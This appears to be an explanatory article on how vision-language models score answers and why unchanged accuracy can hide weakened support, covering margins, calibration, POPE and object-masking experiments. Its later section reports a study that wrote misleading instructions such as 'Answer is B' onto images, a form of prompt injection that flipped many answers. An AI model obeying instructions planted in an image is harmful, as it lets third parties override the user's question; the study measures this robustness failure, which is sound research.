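# Weakened support behind unchanged answers in vision-language models

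## How a vision-language model scores its answers and what accuracy counts

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Researchers mostly grade them by accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. To produce an answer, a VLM gives a numerical score to every word or word fragment that could come next. These scores can change substantially without changing the answer.

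Suppose a model is given a photograph of a kitchen with a chair in it and asked, "Is there a chair in the image?" It gives "yes" a probability of 0.993 and "no" a probability of 0.007. When most of the chair is painted over and the question is repeated, "yes" gets 0.622 and "no" gets 0.378. The model answers "yes" both times, and a grader marks both answers correct, so accuracy doesn't change. Weakened support means that the correct answer loses probability, or part of its lead over other answers, but still scores highest. The figures here are made up, but Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, report the pattern in real VLMs after masking objects in photographs.

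### From image to answer

In the usual design, a VLM's vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A grid of 24 by 24 patches gives 576 vectors. Another component projects these vectors into the space used by the language decoder, and the projected vectors are called image tokens. The decoder processes the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence.

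At the end of that processing the decoder produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, and it can be any number, positive or negative. On its own it means little: add 3 to every logit and the model behaves exactly as before. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / [sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary]

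where z_yes is the logit of "yes". The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Under greedy decoding, the standard choice in these evaluations, the model outputs the token with the highest probability, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. For a yes/no question the first token normally settles the matter, and Lan and colleagues therefore read the scores at that position without generating any text.

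Scoring needs a slight extension when a multiple-choice option is several tokens long. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compute the log-likelihood of each option given the image and the question, and take the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer.

Top-1 accuracy is then the share of questions on which the highest-scoring answer is the correct one. It depends on the order of the scores and on nothing else. A correct answer at 0.51 against 0.49 counts for as much as one at 0.999 against 0.001. (If the model sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities, the difference would show: the painted-over chair would draw a "no" more than a third of the time.)

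### The margin

The margin measures the distance that accuracy leaves out. For a yes/no question whose correct answer is "yes", it is

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

in natural logarithms, and for a question whose correct answer is "no" the two terms change places. A positive margin thus always means that the model is right, and a negative one that it is wrong. Because both probabilities share the same softmax denominator, the denominator cancels, and the margin equals the difference between the two logits, z_yes − z_no. Exponentiating it gives odds. A margin of 5 means that the model rates the correct answer about 148 times as probable as the other.

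When there are several options, the margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. Altering the image may change which wrong answer is most probable.

Many studies report a related quantity, the lead of the model's chosen answer over the runner-up. Wani and colleagues define "margin" this way in their formula, although earlier in the paper they describe it as the gap between the correct answer and the top distractor. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study of compressed language models, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) use a "top margin" that also measures the chosen answer's lead, but they subtract probabilities instead of their logarithms.

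The lead over the runner-up is never negative, and it equals the margin only when the prediction is correct. Suppose a question has four options, B is correct, and the model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and the other two 0.1 each. The lead is 0.51 and the margin is −0.51. If the model moves to 0.7 for A and 0.15 for B, the lead grows to 1.54 and the margin drops to −1.54, because the model now favors the wrong answer more strongly. Wrong answers can also have sizable leads in practice. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dutta and colleagues found an average top margin of 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong.

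Another convention suits comparisons between two versions of a model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which examines how far a decision model can shrink before its decisions change, measures the margin from the original model's top option. The margin becomes negative when the compressed model picks a different option, whether or not the original choice was good.

### Margin and probability

When "yes" and "no" are the only answers in play, the probability of the correct one follows from the margin m by the logistic function:

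p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A margin of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, a margin of 2 gives 0.881, and a margin of 0.5 gives 0.622. At a margin of zero, the two answers tie. Figures from real models fit this curve. Lan and colleagues report a median margin of 2.44 with a median probability of 0.92, and 0.81 with 0.69.

The formula does not hold between the mean margin and the mean probability. On unaltered images the mean margin was 4.56, which the formula would convert to 0.99, but the mean probability was 0.93. Because the function is curved, averaging the converted margins gives a different result from converting the average margin. Readers therefore cannot calculate a mean probability from a published mean margin.

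The same curvature makes the probability saturate. When the margin falls from 8 to 5, the probability drops from 0.9997 to 0.993, a change that most tables would round away. An equal fall from 3 to 0 takes it from 0.953 to 0.5. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) had this problem when ranking cropped images, several of which had probabilities close to 1, and switched to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit and equals the margin when there are two answers.

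Whether the margin is the better measure depends on the purpose. A fall in the margin from 8 to 5 matters little to someone who wants to know how often a sampled answer would be wrong, but it matters to someone measuring how far an intervention (a deliberate change to the image or the model) moved the scores, because the odds have dropped from about 2,981 to 1 down to 148 to 1. Researchers who study model internals also want graded measurements. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe overwriting a model's internal activations with those from a different prompt. The output typically lands somewhere between the outputs for the two prompts, and they track it through the logits of the competing answers, "Paris" and "Rome" in their example.

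The two measures can also differ because softmax runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.045, with the remainder spread over other tokens. After some change to the image, it gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.03, and the other 0.37 goes to openings such as "There" or "The". The probability of "yes" has fallen by a third, but the ratio of "yes" to "no" is still 20 to 1 and the margin is 3.0, as before. Whether this counts as weakened support depends on what the study is asking. The model prefers "yes" to "no" as strongly as before, but it is less likely to begin its reply with either word. A study that reports only p(yes) cannot distinguish this case from one in which "no" has gained on "yes".

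Single logits have the opposite problem, since one logit can rise only because all of them rose. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a paper on how language models handle multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities for reasons like this. Probabilities help distinguish a change specific to the answer tokens from a shift across the whole vocabulary. With logits, one can see that a component has pushed an option below average, which is hidden after softmax because the option's probability is just another value near zero.

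With more than two options, the logistic formula no longer holds, because the weaker wrong options also receive some of the probability. In a four-option question, if the correct answer has a margin of 2 over one wrong option and the other two are negligible, its probability is 0.881. If it has the same margin over all three wrong options, its probability is 0.711.

### Four invented questions

In this invented example, a model answers four questions about one photograph, then answers them again about a degraded copy. The probabilities come from the two-answer formula.

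| Question | Correct answer | Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | yes | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| Is there a fork? | no | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.988 | 0.931 |
| Is there a car? | yes | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.943 | 0.769 |
| Is there an umbrella? | no | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Mean | | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Every margin is positive in both columns, so the model answers all four questions correctly in both cases. The mean margin halves, but the mean probability of the correct answer falls only from 0.90 to 0.83, mainly because the dog question loses 3.6 units of margin in a range where margin barely affects probability.

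Accuracy would reflect the loss only if a further disturbance reduced the margins. If that disturbance took 1.5 units off every margin, the model would still get three answers right starting from the original image, but two starting from the degraded one. Real disturbances need not reduce every margin equally.

### Unchanged accuracy, unchanged answers, unchanged scores

If a model's scores stay the same, so do its answers, and therefore its accuracy. But accuracy can stay the same when answers change, and answers can stay the same when scores change. Published claims that an alteration made "no difference" often rest on accuracy alone.

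A flip is a change in the model's answer to the same question after the image or the model is altered. Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the accuracy score. *Sirius-Tiamat* gives the simplest case, in which compression may alter 3% of the answers without changing accuracy, provided that gains and losses balance. Dutta and colleagues compared compressed language models with their originals and found that accuracy differed by at most 2% in their main comparison, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They count only changes between right and wrong, and including changes from one wrong option to another on multiple-choice tests would raise their flip figures by a further 20 to 40%.

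Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that two models get the same items right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline from public evaluation records. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. These are text models, and the rate for VLMs may differ, but on any benchmark accuracy stays the same when the compressed model gains as many correct answers as it loses.

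A flip count fixes that problem but does not detect weakened support. All four answers in the invented example stay the same, so its flip rate is zero. Detecting weakened support requires comparing each question's scores before and after, and even detailed records of right and wrong answers do not contain those scores.

### POPE

Much of the evidence on VLMs comes from POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It tests for object hallucination, in which a model reports objects that are not in the image. Every question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", with only the object changing. The standard version uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object, and asks six questions about each photograph. The correct answer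 is "yes" for three of them and "no" for the other three.

The absent objects are chosen by one of three procedures. Random sampling picks any absent object, popular sampling picks the absent objects most frequent in the dataset, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often appear with the objects in the image, such as a keyboard when the image shows a laptop. Each procedure yields a set of 3,000 questions, and the 1,500 "yes" questions are the same in all three sets. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger edition that adds two image collections and has 27,000 question-answer pairs.

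POPE is convenient for measuring margins because its questions follow a fixed template and have only two possible answers. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so MultiModal-GPT, an early model that answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial sets, scored exactly 50% accuracy. A general lean towards "yes" also distorts margins, raising them on questions where "yes" is correct and lowering them where "no" is. If a study measures only the questions where "yes" is correct, a smaller margin could therefore come from either a loss of visual evidence or a weaker lean towards "yes".

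Some of the benchmark's labels are also wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-annotated all 500 images and judged 9.3% of the "yes" labels wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. The original annotators had, for example, marked a scooter as a motorcycle and overlooked people in the background. Because the label determines the sign of the margin, a model that confidently and correctly answers that there is no motorcycle receives a large negative margin. Many models still exceed 90% on both kinds of question after the labels are corrected, so their accuracies can differ only slightly.

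### Calibration and AUROC

A user can't tell from accuracy or the margin how far to trust a given answer. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. Confidence usually means the probability of the answer the model chose. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 of them right.

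The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 51 (85%) are correct, and the other has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.65, of which 28 (70%) are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

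Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their time were markedly overconfident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the predicted probabilities got worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that some newer families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated, so large networks are not inherently overconfident. A smaller margin can improve an overconfident model's calibration, for example by lowering its confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 on answers that are right 90% of the time.

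AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal, such as the model's confidence, is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If three correct answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and two wrong ones have 0.70 and 0.55, the correct answer ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so on yes/no questions, halving the model's lead on every answer would leave it unchanged, while calibration error could rise or fall.

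Faults in the labels also affect AUROC, because the labels determine which answers count as correct. *SpecLook* (2026), which tests ways of judging when a VLM's answer is reliable, graded the same POPE answers against the original labels and then against those of Neuhaus and Hein, who had also removed the ambiguous questions. For one of the paper's two models, the AUROC of its main reliability score rose from 80.5% to 89.6%.

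## The object in question is removed from the image

Removing an object from a photograph and asking about it again can test whether a model's "yes" depends on seeing the object. Lan and colleagues did this with seven open VLMs of 4 to 32 billion parameters and looked at margins as well as answers. In an earlier, cruder experiment, they deleted random parts of the image, and accuracy fell much less than they expected.

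### Deleting parts of the image at random

In that experiment they deleted 25%, 50% or 75% of the image tokens just before the tokens entered the language decoder. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B (the number before "B" is the model's parameter count in billions) lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the share deleted, but only about 3 percentage points even at 75%. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B showed no steady decline, and both scored slightly higher with 25% of the tokens deleted than with none deleted. The study's POPE set has 300 questions, so a 3-point loss is about nine questions, and a slight gain may be one or two.

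Lan and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: image tokens may duplicate one another's information, POPE may require only a coarse impression of the scene, or the model may guess well from regularities in language. They also note in a footnote that deleting a token may not delete the content of its patch. Patches exchange information inside the vision encoder, so the token for a patch of floor may contain information about the chair standing on it. Their later experiments avoid this problem by altering the image before the encoder processes it.

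The seven models answered POPE questions about pictures that were intact, partly blackened, or mixed with random noise. The "no image" condition used a plain black picture because some models do not accept a question without an image. Accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98 on intact pictures, 0.85 to 0.89 with the top half black, and 0.76 to 0.81 with the bottom-left quarter black as well. It was 0.54 to 0.75 with 75% noise and 0.50 to 0.57 with the plain black picture, where guessing gives 0.50.

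The pooled figure understates these losses, which the paper treats as small for such severe damage. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and blackening a picture doesn't make an absent object appear. Separate figures for present and absent objects are available for a variant of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", which two of the models never used. With three quarters of the picture black, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on present objects fell from 0.92 to 0.61 and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.95 to 0.58, while both stayed above 0.95 on absent objects. Some of the new "no" answers were presumably true of what remained visible, since the object may have been in the black part.

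The same imbalance may explain a result in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which blurred pictures step by step until no outline was recognizable. About half of the answers on RePOPE, the relabeled version of POPE, never changed, and more than 90% of those answers were correct. A model that answers "no" more often as the blur increases would produce much the same figures, because "no" is the right answer to about half of the questions.

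### Mask, box and swap

For the targeted edits, Lan and colleagues kept only POPE questions whose answer is "yes", since the object must be in the image to be removed. GPT-5 extracted the object's name from the question. Grounding DINO, a detector that locates objects from a text description, then drew a box around the object, and the segmentation model SAM2 marked the object's pixels.

The black mask sets exactly those pixels to black. The black box blackens the detector's whole rectangle, including any background inside it. For the swap, Gemini 3 replaced the object with an unrelated one and kept the rest of the scene the same. The question did not change.

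The mask leaves evidence of the object. A chair-shaped black area still has the outline of a chair and is where a chair would be. The box hides the outline but also part of the surroundings, so if it has a larger effect than the mask, either loss could be the reason.

The share of "yes" answers on POPE was as follows. The swap figures do not include Molmo.

| Model | Original | Black mask | Black box | Swap |
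|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.46 | – |

Averaged over the seven models, the yes rate falls from 0.96 to 0.82 with the mask and to 0.62 with the box. Most answers are still "yes" with the mask, but Molmo's yes rate falls by 27 points, and Qwen3-VL-4B answers "yes" for fewer than half of the boxed pictures.

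The effect also depends on the benchmark. On MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning, the same two edits lower the average yes rate from 0.81 to 0.58 and then to 0.34. Something about POPE's photographs or questions therefore makes models more likely to keep answering "yes", perhaps the everyday scenes in which the objects appear. The paper also reports yes rates for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require general knowledge, but these are probably accuracies, since the values for intact pictures match the accuracies in another of its tables to two decimals. Adding the box lowers them from 0.77–0.90 to 0.60–0.74.

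### What happened to the margins

Lan and colleagues report the margin of "yes" over "no" for 149 POPE questions whose answer is "yes". The last two columns give the share of questions on which this margin was lower than with the original image and the share on which it was lower by more than 1.

| Picture | Mean margin | Median margin | Mean p(yes) | Median p(yes) | Fell | Fell by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
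| Original | 4.56 | 5.13 | 0.93 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Black mask | 2.20 | 2.44 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 86% | 62% |
| Black box | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 88% | 67% |
| Swap | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 87% | 68% |
| Plain black | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 92% | 89% |

For the median question, the odds of "yes" fall from about 168 to 1 on the original image to 11 to 1 under the mask and just over 2 to 1 under the box. The first drop is barely visible in the median probability, which falls only from 0.99 to 0.92.

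The plain black picture serves as a rough zero point because it contains neither the object nor a scene. The mean margin is 4.71 lower with it than with the original. The mask produces half of that drop (2.36), and the box produces 73%. So about half of the support that the whole picture gave to "yes" remains after the object's pixels are removed. The remaining support could come from the object's outline, the surrounding scene, or a second object of the same kind that the mask missed.

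The mask did not lower the margin on 21 of the 149 questions. Faulty masks may explain some of these cases. Others may be due to wrong "yes" labels in POPE, where the image never contained the object in question.

After the swap, "yes" is the wrong answer. The mean margin for the correct answer is −1.05, so on average the model favored "yes" even though the object was no longer in the picture.

### How many unchanged answers lost support

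Lan and colleagues conclude from these results that a prediction may stay the same even when the model's support for it has weakened substantially. The table doesn't show this directly, because it pools the questions on which the model still favored "yes" with those on which it switched to "no". The large falls could in principle have occurred mostly on the questions where the answer changed.

The published figures do set a minimum, however. Let y be the share of questions on which the model still favors "yes" under the mask, and d the share on which the margin fell by more than 1. If y and d add up to more than 1, the two groups must overlap, and the share of questions in both is at least

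y + d − 1

Every question in the overlap has a positive margin after a fall of more than 1 unit, so its margin was also positive before the fall. The model therefore favored "yes" both times, and every answer in the overlap is correct and unchanged.

The table gives d = 0.62, and 93 of the 149 margins fell by more than 1. It doesn't give y, the share of margins that are positive under the mask, but the median is positive, so at least 75 margins are positive. At least 75 + 93 − 149 = 19 questions, just under 13%, are therefore in both groups.

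That minimum is weak, because a median of 2.44 suggests that far more than half of the margins were positive. The seven models' yes rates under the mask range from 0.67 to 0.94. Using these rates as y would give a minimum of 29% for Molmo and 56% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The overlap cannot exceed 62%, because only 62% of the margins fell by more than 1.

The table doesn't name its model, but the other results narrow the choice. Every percentage in it corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 149, which suggests a single model rather than an average over several. Both medians are positive, so the model favored "yes" on at least half of the boxed pictures and at least half of the swapped ones. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B have yes rates that high in both conditions. LLaVA fits better, because Gemma said "yes" to just half of the swapped pictures, so its median margin should be close to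 zero, and the table gives 0.94. The minimum is 49% with LLaVA's yes rate under the mask and 45% with Gemma's.

This identification assumes that the yes rates and the margins come from the same pictures and prompts, but they may not. Lan and colleagues report in their supplement that only 117 of the 149 questions remained after filtering for the swap, and that all the targeted edits use those 117. But the percentages in the margin table do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 117. The swap row implies that 129 questions had a lower margin, which is more than the 117 usable swapped pictures.

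The discrepancy could matter a good deal for the swap. Suppose the table includes the 32 pictures that failed the filter, and that the object was still fully visible in all of them, so they kept the original mean margin of 4.56. The other 117 pictures would then need a mean of only 0.09 to produce the overall mean of 1.05. This is an extreme case, and the yes rates after the swap show that models do say that removed objects are present. Still, the swap margin is less certain than its two decimals suggest. For the mask, any failed edits would have the opposite effect on the paper's argument, because they would make the fall in support look smaller than it was.

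### Asking for a list of objects

Naming the object in a yes/no question may itself encourage a "yes", so Lan and colleagues also asked for the most likely objects in the image without naming any. For the 117 filtered pictures, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by its probability at the first position of the reply, then looked up the rank of the object's name before and after the swap.

The median rank fell from 85 on the original pictures to 458 after the swap, and the mean probability fell from 0.00069 to 0.00014, about a fifth of its original value. According to the paper, the low ranks suggest that the model represents the object only weakly even when it is visible, which may be one reason removing it has so little effect on accuracy.

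The low ranks can't support that inference, because the test measures only the first token of the reply. A list may begin with a number, a dash or a phrase such as "The image shows". If it begins with an object, a photograph of a kitchen has a dozen candidates, and the model may name the table first even if it has identified the chair with high confidence. In either case "chair" gets a low probability at the first position. Rank 85 out of tens of thousands of tokens is fairly high for a word that need not come first.

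The test uses only the first token of an object's name, which creates another difficulty when the name has several tokens. "Baseball glove" and "baseball bat" may start with the same token, so the score for "baseball glove" may reflect either object.

The comparison before and after the swap is more useful because the prompt and the scored token stay the same. The object's name became less probable when the object was gone, and the question could not have suggested the name. This agrees with the margins, but the drop in rank from 85 to 458 does not show how many answers changed.

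### The missing comparison mask

The mask that produced the fall of 2.36 both removed the object and added a black patch. Such patches are rare in ordinary photographs, and one might lower support for "yes" anywhere in the image. Blackening an area of the same size and shape elsewhere and subtracting the resulting fall would separate the two effects, but Lan and colleagues report no such control.

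They also report margins only for questions whose answer is "yes", and a general shift towards "no" would lower those margins too. Accuracy on absent objects gives weak evidence of such a shift. In the variant with the "unknown" option, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly rejected 96% of absent objects on intact pictures and 99% when the top half was black. The difference is only four questions, and accuracy this close to 100% has little room to rise. Margins on the "no" questions would show any such shift much better.

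The control does exist for chest X-rays. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 452 X-rays on which radiologists had marked the region showing a finding, such as fluid around the lung. They asked models whether the finding was present and counted how many correct answers changed when they blackened that region. For comparison, they did the same with an equal area in the farthest corner and with an equal area at an anatomically matched position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest.

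| Model | Marked region | Corner | Matched position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |

The marked region had the largest effect in all three models, so its content does matter. But for Qwen3-VL-32B, which Lan and colleagues also tested, a mask in the matched position changed nearly as many answers as a mask over the finding itself. Without this control, one would have credited all 17.5% to the finding.

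The choice of control region also matters. When a condition affects both lungs, a matched mask on the opposite side can hide real evidence. In all three models, this mask disturbed answers most often on edema, a build-up of fluid that commonly appears on both sides. Similarly, in a kitchen photograph, a control mask over the table beside a missing chair would hide evidence about the chair. The corner of the image may be too easy a comparison, since it often contains little of interest.

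These figures count changed answers and do not measure margins. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies the control to probabilities. It measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls when a mask covers the object, then subtracts the largest fall caused by masking any of several other regions. A negative result means that masking at least one other region lowered the probability more than masking the object did. For LLaVA, the results were significantly more negative on questions it answered wrongly than on those it answered correctly, while a LLaMA model showed no such difference. The test is demanding because it uses the most damaging of the other masks rather than their average. Masking informative context could therefore make the result negative even in a model that detects the object well.

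Nobody has published this comparison for the POPE margins. The difference between the mask and the box can't substitute for it, because the box is both larger and closer to the relevant context. We therefore don't know how much of the 2.36 comes from losing the object.

### Whether support ought to fall

A model should become less sure that an object is there when the evidence for it disappears, so in this respect the smaller margins are a sign that the model works. Lan and colleagues object that the margins fall too little, staying well above those for the plain black picture, and that accuracy doesn't reflect the fall.

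Whether the margins fall too little depends on what the right answer is once the object has been blacked out, and the paper uses two standards. In its yes-rate tables, a lower rate counts as better, as if the answer were now "no". But where it discusses the margins, the correct answer is still "yes", as it was for the original photograph. Both standards can be defended, since no chair is visible in the edited picture but the room had one, and someone who knows that a black area covers part of the scene may reasonably take the question to be about the room.

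On that second reading, the surroundings are legitimate evidence. Zhang, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Lift-the-flap*, tested how well people use it. They covered one object with a black box in each of 573 photographs from MSCOCO, which POPE also uses, and asked people to name the hidden object. Online participants saw the rest of the picture blurred and could click to reveal small areas. They were right 37% of the time after one click and 48% after eight. In the laboratory, people who viewed a picture for 1.6 seconds were right 56% of the time. Random guessing among the 80 kinds of object would be right 1.25% of the time. The comparison with POPE is loose, because the participants knew that the box hid an object and had to name it unaided, whereas a POPE question names an object and asks whether it is in the image.

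Bayes' rule shows how far the margin should fall for an ideal observer:

log-odds of a chair = log-odds from the surroundings + log of the likelihood ratio from the hidden region

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the pixels in that region are if there is a chair than if there isn't. A black box removes this second term and leaves the first. If seven in ten such kitchens with an area of that size hidden contain a chair, the margin should be log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The median margin under the box was 0.81, which isn't unreasonable in itself. A black mask in the shape of the chair should leave a larger margin, because the shape is still evidence of a chair. By this standard, the plain black picture is the wrong target, since it removes the surroundings as well. Zhou and colleagues similarly concede that an unchanged answer on their blurred pictures can be justified if enough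 evidence survives.

This defense would need testing. In the experiment, the researchers placed every box over an object. Finding out whether 0.81 is the right amount of support would require placing boxes without regard to the objects, asking about objects that may or may not be behind them, and counting how often "yes" is correct at each margin. A model that answers "yes" whenever it is asked about a chair in a kitchen would do well on the existing images and badly on the new ones.

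The argument from context is much weaker for the swap, because the place where the object stood is in full view and contains something else. Yet the yes rates run from 0.27 to 0.63. The mean margin is 1.05, nearly the same as the 1.14 under the black box, although a visible replacement should be stronger evidence against the old object than a black rectangle is. Subject to the doubt about the 32 extra pictures, these results are better evidence that support falls too little than any the masks provide.

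Other researchers have avoided the ambiguity by filling in the background where the object was. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) took 500 photographs from the MSCOCO split that POPE uses and made 1,727 edited versions, each with all objects of one kind removed. They widened the masks to catch the objects' edges, and people then cleaned up shadows and leftover fragments, such as a cat's tail, that could reveal what had been removed. When the model is asked whether the object is present, the right answer changes from "yes" to "no", and the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images. Questions about the other objects in the scene serve as a control, because their answers should stay the same. Moon and colleagues report that models often change those answers too.

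*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of edit to screen its data. If a model still detects an object after someone has removed it and filled in the background, the model must be relying on context, and the picture is unsuitable for studying how models locate objects. Newer and larger models also make this kind of mistake. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests five proprietary and five open models on pictures with an essential part edited out, and finds that they often report the missing part as visible. Its dataset is small and is meant to show that the failure exists, not to rank the models.

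Relabeling the edited pictures also changes what accuracy can detect. On the swapped pictures, where the label becomes "no", the six models' accuracies range from 0.37 to 0.73, so the failure is clear without checking the margins. Under the black mask, where the original label is kept, the average accuracy is still 0.82, and the drop in the median odds from 168:1 to 11:1 is visible only in the scores.

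## The image is shifted, rotated or written on

When researchers masked an object, a model's support for "yes" could fall because the evidence was missing. Moving a photograph of a chair by a few pixels leaves the chair visible, so missing evidence can't explain a fall in support. Wani and colleagues altered images in ways that mostly keep their meaning, counted how often answers changed, and measured how far the models' internal states moved. They also wrote instructions such as "Answer is B" on the pictures, which adds misleading information. They conclude that the answer often stays the same while the internal state changes substantially. That internal change is evidence of weakened support only if it also affects the answer scores.

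### The alterations and the scoring

The main results come from Qwen3-VL-2B on SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers ran the experiment four times, each on a different random set of 3,500 images. On unaltered images, the model answered 61.7% of the questions correctly.

The researchers shifted each image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels in either direction, and pixels that left one edge reappeared at the other. They also padded or cropped the image by up to 16 pixels, shrank it to 90%, and rotated it by 30 degrees each way. In other tests, they drew a box on the image containing instructions that named up to three options the model had not chosen for the original image. For comparison, they filled the same box with random characters or left it empty.

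Some alterations can change the correct answer to a question. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), which used nearly the same shifts, rotations and overlays, notes that a rotation could affect the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a breakdown by question type to future work. As a partial check, they applied changes that don't move anything in the image to 100 images from GQA, another set of questions about photographs. Blur changed 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while brightness and contrast changed at most 1.8%. Answers therefore also change when the layout stays fixed, although blur and compression remove some detail.

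The researchers scored the options by log-likelihood, without random sampling, so a changed answer reflects changed scores. Their margin is the chosen option's lead, so a smaller margin would be an improvement when the model's answer was wrong, as it was on 38.3% of questions. An average over all questions would mix right and wrong answers.

### How often the answer changed

| Alteration | Answers changed | Images with at least one change |
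|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Shrinking | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Shrinking and padding | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Written instruction | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Random text | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Empty box | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| All alterations | 7.9% | 37.6% |

The empty box changed 4.3% of the answers, and random text added only about 2 percentage points. An instruction added nearly 13 more, so most of its effect comes from the model reading and following it. Wani and colleagues classify this as prompt injection, in which someone inserts an instruction into a model's input, rather than as a failure of vision.

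The 37.6% in the last row depends on how many versions the researchers tried. Their counts imply at least 24 altered versions of each image. If each version had an independent 7.9% chance of changing the answer, at least 86% of the images would show a change. The observed 37.6% is less than half of that, so the changes are concentrated in a minority of images. Those images may have had small margins to begin with, but the paper doesn't give their margins.

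Most of these flips don't change overall accuracy because they cancel out. In 27,944 trials on about 3,500 images, the shifts turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Rotation turned 390 correct answers wrong and 262 wrong answers correct, lowering accuracy by 1.8 points.

Instructions written on the image raised accuracy by 1.9 points because the researchers never used one that named the model's own choice. An instruction could therefore name the correct option only where the model had been wrong. Misleading instructions changed 10.7% of the correct answers. The counts and the overall flip rate suggest that about a third of the wrong answers changed. Wrong answers may have changed more often because they had weaker support, as Dutta and colleagues found in a text model, but some of the instructions shown with them also named the option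 that the picture favored.

### Larger models

Wani and colleagues repeated the SEEDBench test on three families of models.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed by written instructions | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
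| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
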